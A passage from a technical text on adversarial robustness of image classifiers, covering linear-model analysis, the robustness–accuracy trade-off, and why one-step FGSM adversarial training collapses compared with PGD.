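The expression no longer contains a maximisation, and for the usual losses it is convex in w and b, so any local minimum is a global one. The ties that invalidated the corollary to Danskin's theorem occur only where a weight is exactly zero, because changing that pixel value then has no effect on the loss. ‖w‖₁ has a kink at such points, which allows training to hold some weights at exactly zero.

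### Other norms and regularisation

For other limits on the attacker, the dual norm replaces the sum of absolute weights. The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size at most 1. For an ℓ∞ limit it is the sum of the absolute weights, and for an ℓ2 limit it is the Euclidean length of w. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any convex loss, the worst change moves the score up or down by exactly ε‖w‖\*. So an attacker can flip a label only if ε‖w‖\* is at least as large as the absolute score.

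A penalty on the size of the weights is also the standard way to regularise a linear classifier. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for SVMs this is more than a resemblance. An SVM uses the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above 1. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, minimising

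c‖w‖\* + the sum of the hinge losses

is equivalent to minimising the worst sum of hinge losses that an attacker can cause with changes whose sizes add up to at most c. Each unit of change can raise the sum by at most ‖w‖\*. The attacker achieves this by spending the whole budget on an example that is already misclassified, and there must be one because the data aren't separable.

This attacker has a single budget for the whole training set, whereas the attacker in adversarial training can change every image by ε. In adversarial training with the hinge loss, an image with a margin below 1 adds the full ε‖w‖\* to the sum, and an image with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖\* adds nothing. Ordinary regularisation therefore protects against a different attacker from the one in the min–max problem. It still gives some protection, which fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that strongly regularised SVMs have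 less tilted boundaries.

### A worked example

Suppose an input has one strong feature with value 1 and 400 weak features with value 0.05, all pointing towards the correct label. A classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.1, with b = 0. Its margin is 1 + 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3. The absolute weights add up to 41, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the margin by 4.1.

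| Features used | Margin | ‖w‖₁ | Worst-case margin at ε = 0.1 | ε that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 3 | 41 | −1.1 | 0.073 |
| Strong only | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weak only | 2 | 40 | −2 | 0.05 |

Almost all the damage comes from the weak features, each of which the attacker changes from 0.05 to −0.05. A feature with value v and positive weight w contributes w(v − ε) to the worst-case margin, so it helps only if v is greater than ε. If the attacker's 0.1 limited the ℓ2 size of the whole change instead of the change to each feature, the margin would fall by only 0.22.

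With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the classifier that uses every feature has a loss of 0.05 on the unaltered input, compared with 0.31 for the one that uses only the strong feature. Under attack, these losses rise to 1.39 and 0.34. Standard training would therefore choose the classifier that uses every feature, while min–max training would choose the one that uses only the strong feature.

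However, robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy in this example. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, with a weight of 3, has a margin of 3 without an attack, the same as the classifier that uses every feature. Under attack, its margin is 2.7, while the other classifier's is −1.1. Robustness and accuracy conflict only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

### When robustness costs accuracy

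*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses such a case. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

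An attacker with ε = 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. With 400 weak features, η is 0.15 and ε is 0.3, which is too small to reverse the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this affects every classifier, not just linear ones. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ is an error rate rather than a change to the input, its robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19% when standard accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when standard accuracy is 96%.

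To see why, consider a classifier with 99% accuracy. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature disagrees with the label while the weak features support it. The classifier makes errors on only 1% of all examples, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. Now the attacker reverses the weak features. In the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, the input now looks exactly like one of those unusual examples from the other class. To resist the attack, the classifier would have to give the answer that is wrong for the unusual examples, and it does so at most a fifth of the time. A fifth of 95% is 19%. (The remaining 5% of attacked examples can't raise this limit.)

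More data wouldn't help, because the bound follows from the distribution itself, but a different training objective changes the classifier. For η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues prove that an SVM with weights of fixed length that minimises the ordinary expected loss has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% at ε ≥ 2η. If it minimises the worst-case loss instead, both accuracies equal p for any ε below 1. With p = 0.95, adversarial training therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by about 94 points.

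They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust classifier ignored pixels whose correlation was below a certain threshold. In their experiments with networks, adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when they used few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full training sets.

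The theorem depends on a strong assumption about what the attacker is allowed to do. With η = 3/√d and p = 0.95 again, the weak features in a typical example together contribute 18 to the log-odds of the correct label, and the strong feature contributes about 3 when it is right. After the attack the total is about −15, which means odds of more than three million to one in favour of the other label. An ideal classifier that didn't know about the attack would change its answer, which would be the right decision for an ordinary input with these values.

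*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* calls a change consistent if it leaves the score of the true labelling rule unaltered. If that rule is linear with weights w⋆, a consistent change must be perpendicular to w⋆. A classifier whose weights are proportional to w⋆ therefore has no consistent adversarial examples. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier is linear and the attack changes its score, so the attack is inconsistent if we take that classifier as the true rule.

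The theorem is therefore relevant to images only if pixels carry weak evidence about the label and people don't use that evidence, as with the non-robust features discussed later. A person could then still see a panda after most of the statistical evidence had shifted to favour another label. Tsipras and colleagues consider this plausible, and note that nobody has shown people to be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on standard datasets.

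### Adversarial logistic regression

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that uses the logistic loss, to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.25. Because FGSM finds the worst perturbation of a given size for a linear classifier, 99% is the worst-case error at this ε. The attack adds the same pattern of signs to every 3 and the opposite pattern to every 7, and the pattern looks like neither digit.

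For this model, the adversarial training loss on an image is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

(The 2014 paper prints the formula with y also multiplying the penalty, which would lower the loss for one of the two classes.) The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss for some constant λ, but the adversarial penalty is inside the logarithm, so its effect depends on the margin.

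Weight decay always pulls towards smaller weights with strength λ. In adversarial training, each image pulls with strength ε times the probability the model assigns to the wrong label under attack. This is 0.99ε when the worst-case margin is −5, 0.5ε when it is 0, and 0.007ε when it is 5. The penalty therefore fades once the model classifies an image correctly by a large margin. If the model can't reach such margins, the penalty remains, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

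Weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do to a model with several outputs, since a single change to the image can't line up with the weights of every class at once. The overestimate is larger in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, but when they instead applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but didn't improve the result.

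A fading penalty still influences the final classifier, because the part of the gradient that fits the data fades by the same factor and the balance between them stays the same. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that if some linear classifier has a positive worst-case margin on every training example, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to a direction that depends on ε, the one with the largest worst-case margin for weights of a given length.

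One of their datasets has just two examples, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label 1. Standard training tends towards weights in the ratio 2 to 1. With ε = 0.25, adversarial training tends towards (1, 0), dropping the second feature, whose value in the first example is no larger than ε. But convergence is extremely slow. The distance from the final direction shrinks roughly as ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and this ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

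An exact formula for the inner maximum therefore doesn't guarantee fast training. Feng and Paudice also show that for any ε above zero and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent still has a loss well above the minimum. For logistic regression, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the kinks in ‖w‖₁ by adding a variable and a constraint, which gives a smooth problem with much faster guaranteed convergence.

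### Exact results for trained models

In linear regression with squared error, the worst-case loss on an example is the square of |y − x·w| + ε‖w‖\*. Ribeiro and colleagues compare training on this loss with the Lasso, which penalises ‖w‖₁, and with ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm. On data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost the same coefficients, many of them exactly zero. ℓ2 adversarial training behaved much like ridge regression.

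Adversarial training differs from the Lasso and ridge regression when there are more weights than training examples, so that many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. When ε is below a certain threshold, adversarial training gives exactly the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. The Lasso and ridge regression only approach a minimum-norm solution as their penalties shrink to zero.

This solution's robustness depends on matching the norm to the attack. In some of their examples, adding features made the solution with the smallest dual norm more robust. But if we choose the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm and then allow an ℓ∞ attack, their upper bound on the extra error grows as the square root of the number of features. The corrected version of the linear explanation gives the same growth, but here it comes from how we choose among solutions that fit the data equally well. Vilucchio,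 Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, reach a similar conclusion for classification. When data are scarce, penalising the dual norm can improve both robustness and accuracy, and the choice of penalty matters more as ε grows.

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) calculate when adversarial training reduces accuracy. They assume normally distributed inputs and a linear labelling rule, possibly with noise, and let the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in a fixed ratio. If all features are of one type, adversarial training makes almost no difference once n is much larger than d. If there are two types of features that differ in robustness, it still makes a difference. Protecting the less robust features then reduces the number of correctly classified examples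 that an attacker can get misclassified, but raises the ordinary error.

The accuracy lost to robust training also depends on the direction of the attack. When the attack acts mainly in directions irrelevant to the label, a large enough ε in training removes the vulnerability without lowering accuracy. The trade-off appears in directions that help determine the label. In the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, every weak feature is informative, so the theorem covers only such directions and doesn't show that robustness always lowers accuracy.

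Tanner and colleagues tuned an ℓ2 penalty to give the lowest ordinary error, and the result still depended on the ε used in training, so adversarial training isn't just ordinary regularisation with a well-chosen strength. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, finds a closer match for regression on normally distributed data, where ℓ2 adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty that both adjust during training.

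### Mechanism and remedy

The two views are compatible for linear classifiers. The linear explanation accounts for the term ε‖w‖₁ and for why it can be large even when ε is tiny. The min–max view includes this term in the training loss as a remedy, so that training favours using a weak feature only if its benefit outweighs the vulnerability it creates.

The linear case also limits how much of a classifier's vulnerability we can attribute to linearity. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, min–max training raises robust accuracy from below 1% to 95%, yet the classifier is still linear. The improvement comes entirely from moving weight away from features that the attacker can reverse. A linear classifier can't keep its output constant around each training image, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, but it only has to keep the output's sign to resist an attack.

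For a deep network, the input gradient replaces w and varies from image to image, so *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient over the data instead of ‖w‖₁. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a more general result for two-class problems, in which adversarial training amounts to penalising a measure of the decision boundary's length. Neither generalisation makes FGSM exact for a deep network.

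## One gradient step or many

We have to measure whether FGSM finds the worst allowed change to a deep network's input. If the loss were linear across the whole perturbation set, one step would reach the maximum loss. Training on FGSM examples would then solve the min–max problem with a fraction of the computation PGD needs. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, both at ε = 8/255.

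| Training | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 56.1% | 45.8% |

After standard training, a single step fools the network on about two thirds of the images, so the linear approximation is useful even at this distance. PGD also fools it on nearly all the rest. After FGSM training, the approximation is useless for finding adversarial examples. The network classifies FGSM examples about as accurately as the standard network classifies unaltered images, but it gets essentially every PGD example wrong. The gap between the two attacks is smallest after PGD training, at about 10 percentage points.

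This makes one of the 2014 results harder to interpret, because Goodfellow and colleagues measured the benefit of FGSM training mainly with FGSM itself. That test alone can't distinguish a robust network from one like the second in the table.

Mądry and colleagues add that for smaller ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same changes as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. The two views therefore differ mainly on how far from an image the loss stays close to linear, and whether training keeps it that way.

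### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet networks on one-step attacks and found that some of them classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the loss on the correct label, so the perturbation it adds depends on that label. If the attack tended to brighten one corner of every cat picture and darken the same corner of every dog picture, a network could learn to identify the label from that corner. Mądry and colleagues blame label leaking for the failure of FGSM training at large ε, because the attack produces such a restricted set of examples that the network can overfit to them.

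One way to avoid leaking the correct label is to leave it out of the attack, as Kurakin and colleagues did in one of their attacks, which takes a single step towards the label the network considers least likely. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the correct label, and suggests another cause. In networks trained on one-step attacks, the correlation between input gradients on unaltered and attacked images became slightly negative for some small values of ε. Moving further along the original gradient then lowers the loss, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. On this account, the effect comes from the curvature of the loss and can occur without any information about the label leaking.

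### A minimum that defeats the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why training would produce such curvature. FGSM training minimises

L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

instead of the true maximum over the perturbation set. The weights θ affect this expression twice, through the loss itself and through the direction of the attack. Training can therefore lower it by making the network robust, or by bending the loss so that the gradient at the image points towards a harmless change. For a sufficiently flexible network, both solutions reach the lowest possible training loss. Tramèr and colleagues call the second one a degenerate minimum.

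A single pixel is enough to illustrate it. Suppose the attacker can choose any change δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

0.1 + 0.5δ + 1.9δ² − 2.5δ³.

The slope at δ = 0 is 0.5, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.6 there, but the actual loss is zero. FGSM training would therefore treat this image as perfectly learned, even though the loss at δ = −1 is 4. PGD in small steps from δ = 0 also misses the maximum because it gets stuck at a low peak near δ = 0.6. With random starting points, PGD reaches δ = −1 whenever it starts below about −0.11, which happens nearly half the time.

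Tramèr and colleagues looked for the same pattern at ε = 16/256 in two versions of the ImageNet network Inception v3, one standard and one that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of a multi-step attack's loss on the standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the two attacks' changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02. If both attacks had moved every pixel value by the full ε, these cosines would mean that they moved about 56% of the values in the same direction for the standard network and 51% for the other, compared with 50% expected by chance.

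The adversarially trained network had larger input gradients than the standard one, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10. These gradients are misleading, which is a different kind of gradient masking from the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found, where the gradient vanished.

An attacker can easily get around adversarial training that uses one-step examples. A network trained this way misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images and only 26.6% under the one-step attack. One-step examples made on a standard network, Inception v4, raised the error to 36.3%, so the attack worked better without the trained network's own gradients. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

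Adversarial training made the one-step attack itself weaker, so label leaking alone doesn't explain these results. One-step examples computed on the adversarially trained network caused Inception v4 to misclassify 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the standard version. If the network had only learned to recognise the attack's patterns, those patterns should have fooled other networks as often as before.

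As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose taking some of the training attacks from other networks whose weights stay fixed, since training can't weaken those attacks. This reduced Inception v3's error under the strongest transferred attack from 40.8% to about 34%. It didn't protect the network from multi-step attacks computed on its own gradients, which is the case the min–max view is about.

### The return of one-step training

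Researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it with a small change in *Fast is better than free*. They started each attack from a random point in the perturbation set, as PGD does, but still took only one gradient step before the projection. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

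| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

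The one-step networks took about 12 minutes to train and the PGD network took 69. On MNIST, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 (88.77% and 89.90%). For these small networks, Wong and colleagues could also compute the exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, which was 96.8% with one step and 96.7% with PGD. Gradient masking can't inflate these figures, because the computation doesn't rely on an attack. MNIST is a special case, however. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding its pixels to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

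The second row of the table suggests a different explanation for why FGSM training fails. One gradient step is enough to make the network robust at first, but the network then loses all its robustness to PGD within a short stretch of training, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

One suggested explanation is that random starts help by adding variety. FGSM from the original image changes every value by exactly ε (apart from values at the edge of the valid range), so the network trains only on corners of the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by running PGD during training and then moving each perturbation to the nearest corner. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training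 only on corners does no harm if they are well chosen.

Their own explanation is that a random start helps by making the change shorter. With a step of 10/255, the final change has a typical size of about 7/255 per pixel value instead of 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the length, so the shorter change reduces the error by about a quarter. If that is the reason, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work about as well. With early stopping, it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

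Random starts may also help training to recover. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that when the gradient at the image begins to mislead, an attack from a random point can still find the right direction, as in the one-pixel example. To test this, the study removed the random starts and instead trained on PGD examples for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network relapsed several times but recovered, whereas training with random starts alone eventually collapsed for good, after around 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found that random starts only postponed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

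Random starts stop working at larger ε. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs, plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255 and FGSM with random starts up to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero.

### How linearity disappears

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear in that region, because the two gradients are then identical, and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular.

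They tracked this quantity while training ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. This is some of the best evidence for the linear explanation, because a single step across the perturbation set reached almost as high a loss as a step-by-step search. Then, within one epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

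The initial linearity comes partly from the random starting weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that gradient alignment in a randomly initialised one-layer convolutional network is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches, and close to 1 when ε is small relative to the image. Gradient alignment in ResNet-18 started at 0.85. Theorems on random networks by Bubeck, Bartlett and their colleagues also support the idea that random weights contribute to the linearity.

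To see what destroys the linearity, they trained a one-layer network with four filters, and it also collapsed. One filter had become a type of edge detector known to amplify fine noise. On an unaltered image, its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it were mostly off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the input gradient almost completely. The filter's weights had also grown much larger than the others'. Setting these weights to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find any such filter in deep networks.

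GradAlign aims to prevent collapse in one-step training by adding 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The min–max objective stays the same, but the penalty keeps the network linear enough for one step to approximate the inner maximum. In the reported experiments, it prevented collapse at every ε tested, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. More attack steps don't always prevent collapse, since training with two-step PGD also collapsed at large ε.

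GradAlign did less well in later tests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it at ε = 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, and all three of their runs collapsed. Whether the penalty prevents collapse evidently depends on the rest of the training set-up.

### Weight drift

The closest look at a collapse so far is Pan's (2026) *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and an exponential moving average of the weights that reflects roughly the last 2,000 training steps. The table compares the current weights just before the collapse and 100 batches later.

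| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did. In the same measurements, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, although ten steps still broke the network, so a weak test can be badly misleading. The images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

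Pan then measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69–77% along this line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. Tramèr and colleagues instead argue that training moves toward the degenerate minimum because the loss under the training attack is lower there.

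The evidence for aimless drift is weaker than it looks. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, which trains the network to assign the correct label a probability below 1. With the setting used here, the loss can't fall below about 1.5, while uniform guessing gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is a sizeable part of that range. Pan also reports that under plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average the same way. We would expect a consistent direction if the training loss rewarded the collapse, at least in that case.

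The remedy is to replace the current weights with the averaged ones as soon as accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs it never dropped by more than 6.5 points, and in every collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. On one run that was about to collapse, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

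This reset isn't enough to make plain FGSM training work. Pan combines it with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions of an image. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same benchmark produced the following CIFAR-10 results, using each method's best checkpoint.

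| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.09% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% |
| Pan's method with the reset | 50.45% |
| PGD | 44.33% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% |

One-step training can therefore match PGD on this dataset in about half the time. But it still relies on a multi-step attack to detect a collapse, and four runs without one are too few to rule out further collapses. Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

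### Hidden triggers

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that someone plants in training data so that the network later outputs a chosen label when the pattern appears. In their account, a collapsed network has one pathway that processes the picture and another that responds to the attack's perturbation, which carries a faint pattern typical of the correct class. This explanation resembles label leaking but adds a separate pathway.

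To test it, they added a penalty that discourages each image's change from resembling the average change for its class. At ε = 16/255, FGSM with random starts had left the network with no robustness. With the penalty, it didn't collapse and kept 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average for their layer. Penalising only these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights did not. The outliers resemble the oversized filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network.

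The remedy's success doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, because several quite different penalties also prevent the collapse. One of the paper's own measurements also seems to conflict with the diagnosis. In the healthy network, the attack's changes differed clearly from class to class, but after the collapse the changes for different classes overlapped almost completely. If the network identifies the label from a class-specific pattern, we would expect the classes to be easier to tell apart after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that the pattern is only a small part of each change.

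### Choosing the step size from the curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe the collapse as overfitting to one value of ε. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and moved images different distances along the FGSM direction. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at −2/255 and low at −6/255. The loss along this line rises and falls like the curve in the one-pixel example.

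If a full step can overshoot the peak, the attack should take a shorter one. Let g be the input gradient at the starting point and p the vector of its signs. If the loss is quadratic, a step of size α raises it by

α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. When the curvature pᵀHp is negative, this is largest at α = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H would take far too long, but the gradient g′ after a trial step of size α₀ gives the same information, because g′ = g + α₀Hp. Substituting this gives

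α = α₀ / (1 − v), with v = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁.

The ratio v is the slope after the trial step divided by the slope before it. For a linear loss, v equals 1 and the method uses the largest step it allows, 2ε. With the paper's settings and ε = 8/255, it shortens the step only when v falls below about 0.68. Training already computes nearly everything needed for g′ when it updates the weights, so the method takes the ratio from earlier batches with almost no extra computation. It then draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α.

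The step sizes the method chooses show how close to linear the loss is. On CIFAR-10, it used the maximum step almost throughout, so the loss stayed close enough to linear for a step of that size. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it repeatedly had to shorten the step. There it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise and does well on CIFAR-10, reached 1.90%. An ε that is safe for one-step training on one dataset can therefore be too large on another.

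### Starting from a robust network

The starting weights also matter. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took image transformers already trained to be robust on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets with plain FGSM. No run collapsed at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. With a Swin transformer, fine-tuning with FGSM instead of seven-step PGD lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD by an average of 0.39 points at the smaller ε and 1.39 points at the larger one. FGSM took a quarter of the time. Adding random starts or GradAlign did not improve the results further.

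On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, FGSM training began to overfit at ε = 12/255 when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, but was stable even at 32/255 when they trained only the final layer. They suggest that restricting which weights can change keeps the network away from the degenerate minimum. This fits the argument of Tramèr and colleagues, since a network that can't change its features is less able to change the shape of the loss around each image.

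However, one step can be insufficient even when training is stable. At ε = 32/255, the network whose final layer was trained with FGSM never collapsed, but it was only about half as robust as the one trained with PGD. The directions found by FGSM and PGD also grew further apart as ε increased. At large ε, the loss is therefore too curved for a one-step attack, even without the extra curvature that catastrophic overfitting produces.

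### Over what range the linear explanation holds

The table collects the values of ε at which plain or randomly started FGSM training worked.

| Setting | Worked up to | First reported trouble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain FGSM, 30 epochs | 6/255 | 7/255 |
| CIFAR-10, random starts, 30 epochs | 9/255 | 10/255 |
| ImageNet, random starts | 4/255 | 6/255 |
| Caltech256, fine-tuning all weights | 8/255 | 12/255 |
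| Caltech256, training the final layer only | 32/255 | no collapse |

These limits depend on the length of training and the dataset. Longer training lowers them, as the collapse at epoch 70 with random starts shows, and the limit is lower on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10. They also measure whether one step is good enough for training, which is a looser requirement than finding the exact maximum.

The linear explanation holds only locally. When no pixel changes by more than a few 255ths of its range, the loss is usually close enough to linear for one gradient step to find a damaging change. Ordinary networks are already vulnerable to changes this small, so near-linearity can still help explain why they have adversarial examples. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a linear approximation describes only part of what an attacker can do to a standard network. At 16/256 on ImageNet, a one-step attack reached less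 than a fifth of the loss found by a multi-step attack.

The broader 2014 claim that near-linearity follows from the way people design networks doesn't hold. ResNet-18 has the same ReLU units before and after a collapse, but its loss is close to linear only before it. Goodfellow and colleagues also expected less linear models to resist attack, but the collapsed network is far less linear and has no robustness to PGD.

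## Less linear or less steep

Robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones close to the images, although they ought to be less linear if near-linearity causes adversarial examples. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, first after standard training and then after 20 extra epochs on adversarial examples.

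| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| With extra training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 56.9% |

Twenty gradient steps do far more damage than one against the standard network, but only slightly more against the other network, as we would expect if its loss were almost linear across the perturbation set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that linearity near the data helps robustness, and they contrast this with the 2014 claim that networks are too linear. However, the two groups use "linear" for different properties.

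### Three meanings of linearity

A classifier can respond linearly far from the data, which makes it confident about meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues found this behaviour on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A convolutional maxout network gave some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of images of pure noise.

A classifier is locally linear if its gradient hardly changes within the perturbation set, and steep if a small change to the input changes the output a lot. The dot-product argument depends on steepness, even though steepness is not a kind of linearity.

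Suppose the score for the correct label is 1 at the original image and falls as an attacker increases the distance t from it. The predicted label changes when the score reaches zero.

| Score | Steepness at the image | Locally linear | Distance at which the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 − 10t | 10 | yes | 0.1 |
| 1 − 1,000t² | 0 | no | 0.03 |

The first two scores are equally linear, but one is ten times as easy to attack. The third is the least linear and is flat at the image, yet it is the easiest to attack. Steepness matters only relative to the margin, because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes it ten times as steep without moving its decision boundary.

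Correcting a network's behaviour far from the data doesn't make the network less steep. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, without harming its accuracy on digits. A single FGSM step from a noise image still fooled it.

### Steepness and curvature in the loss

To separate steepness from local linearity, we can add one more term to the approximation behind FGSM:

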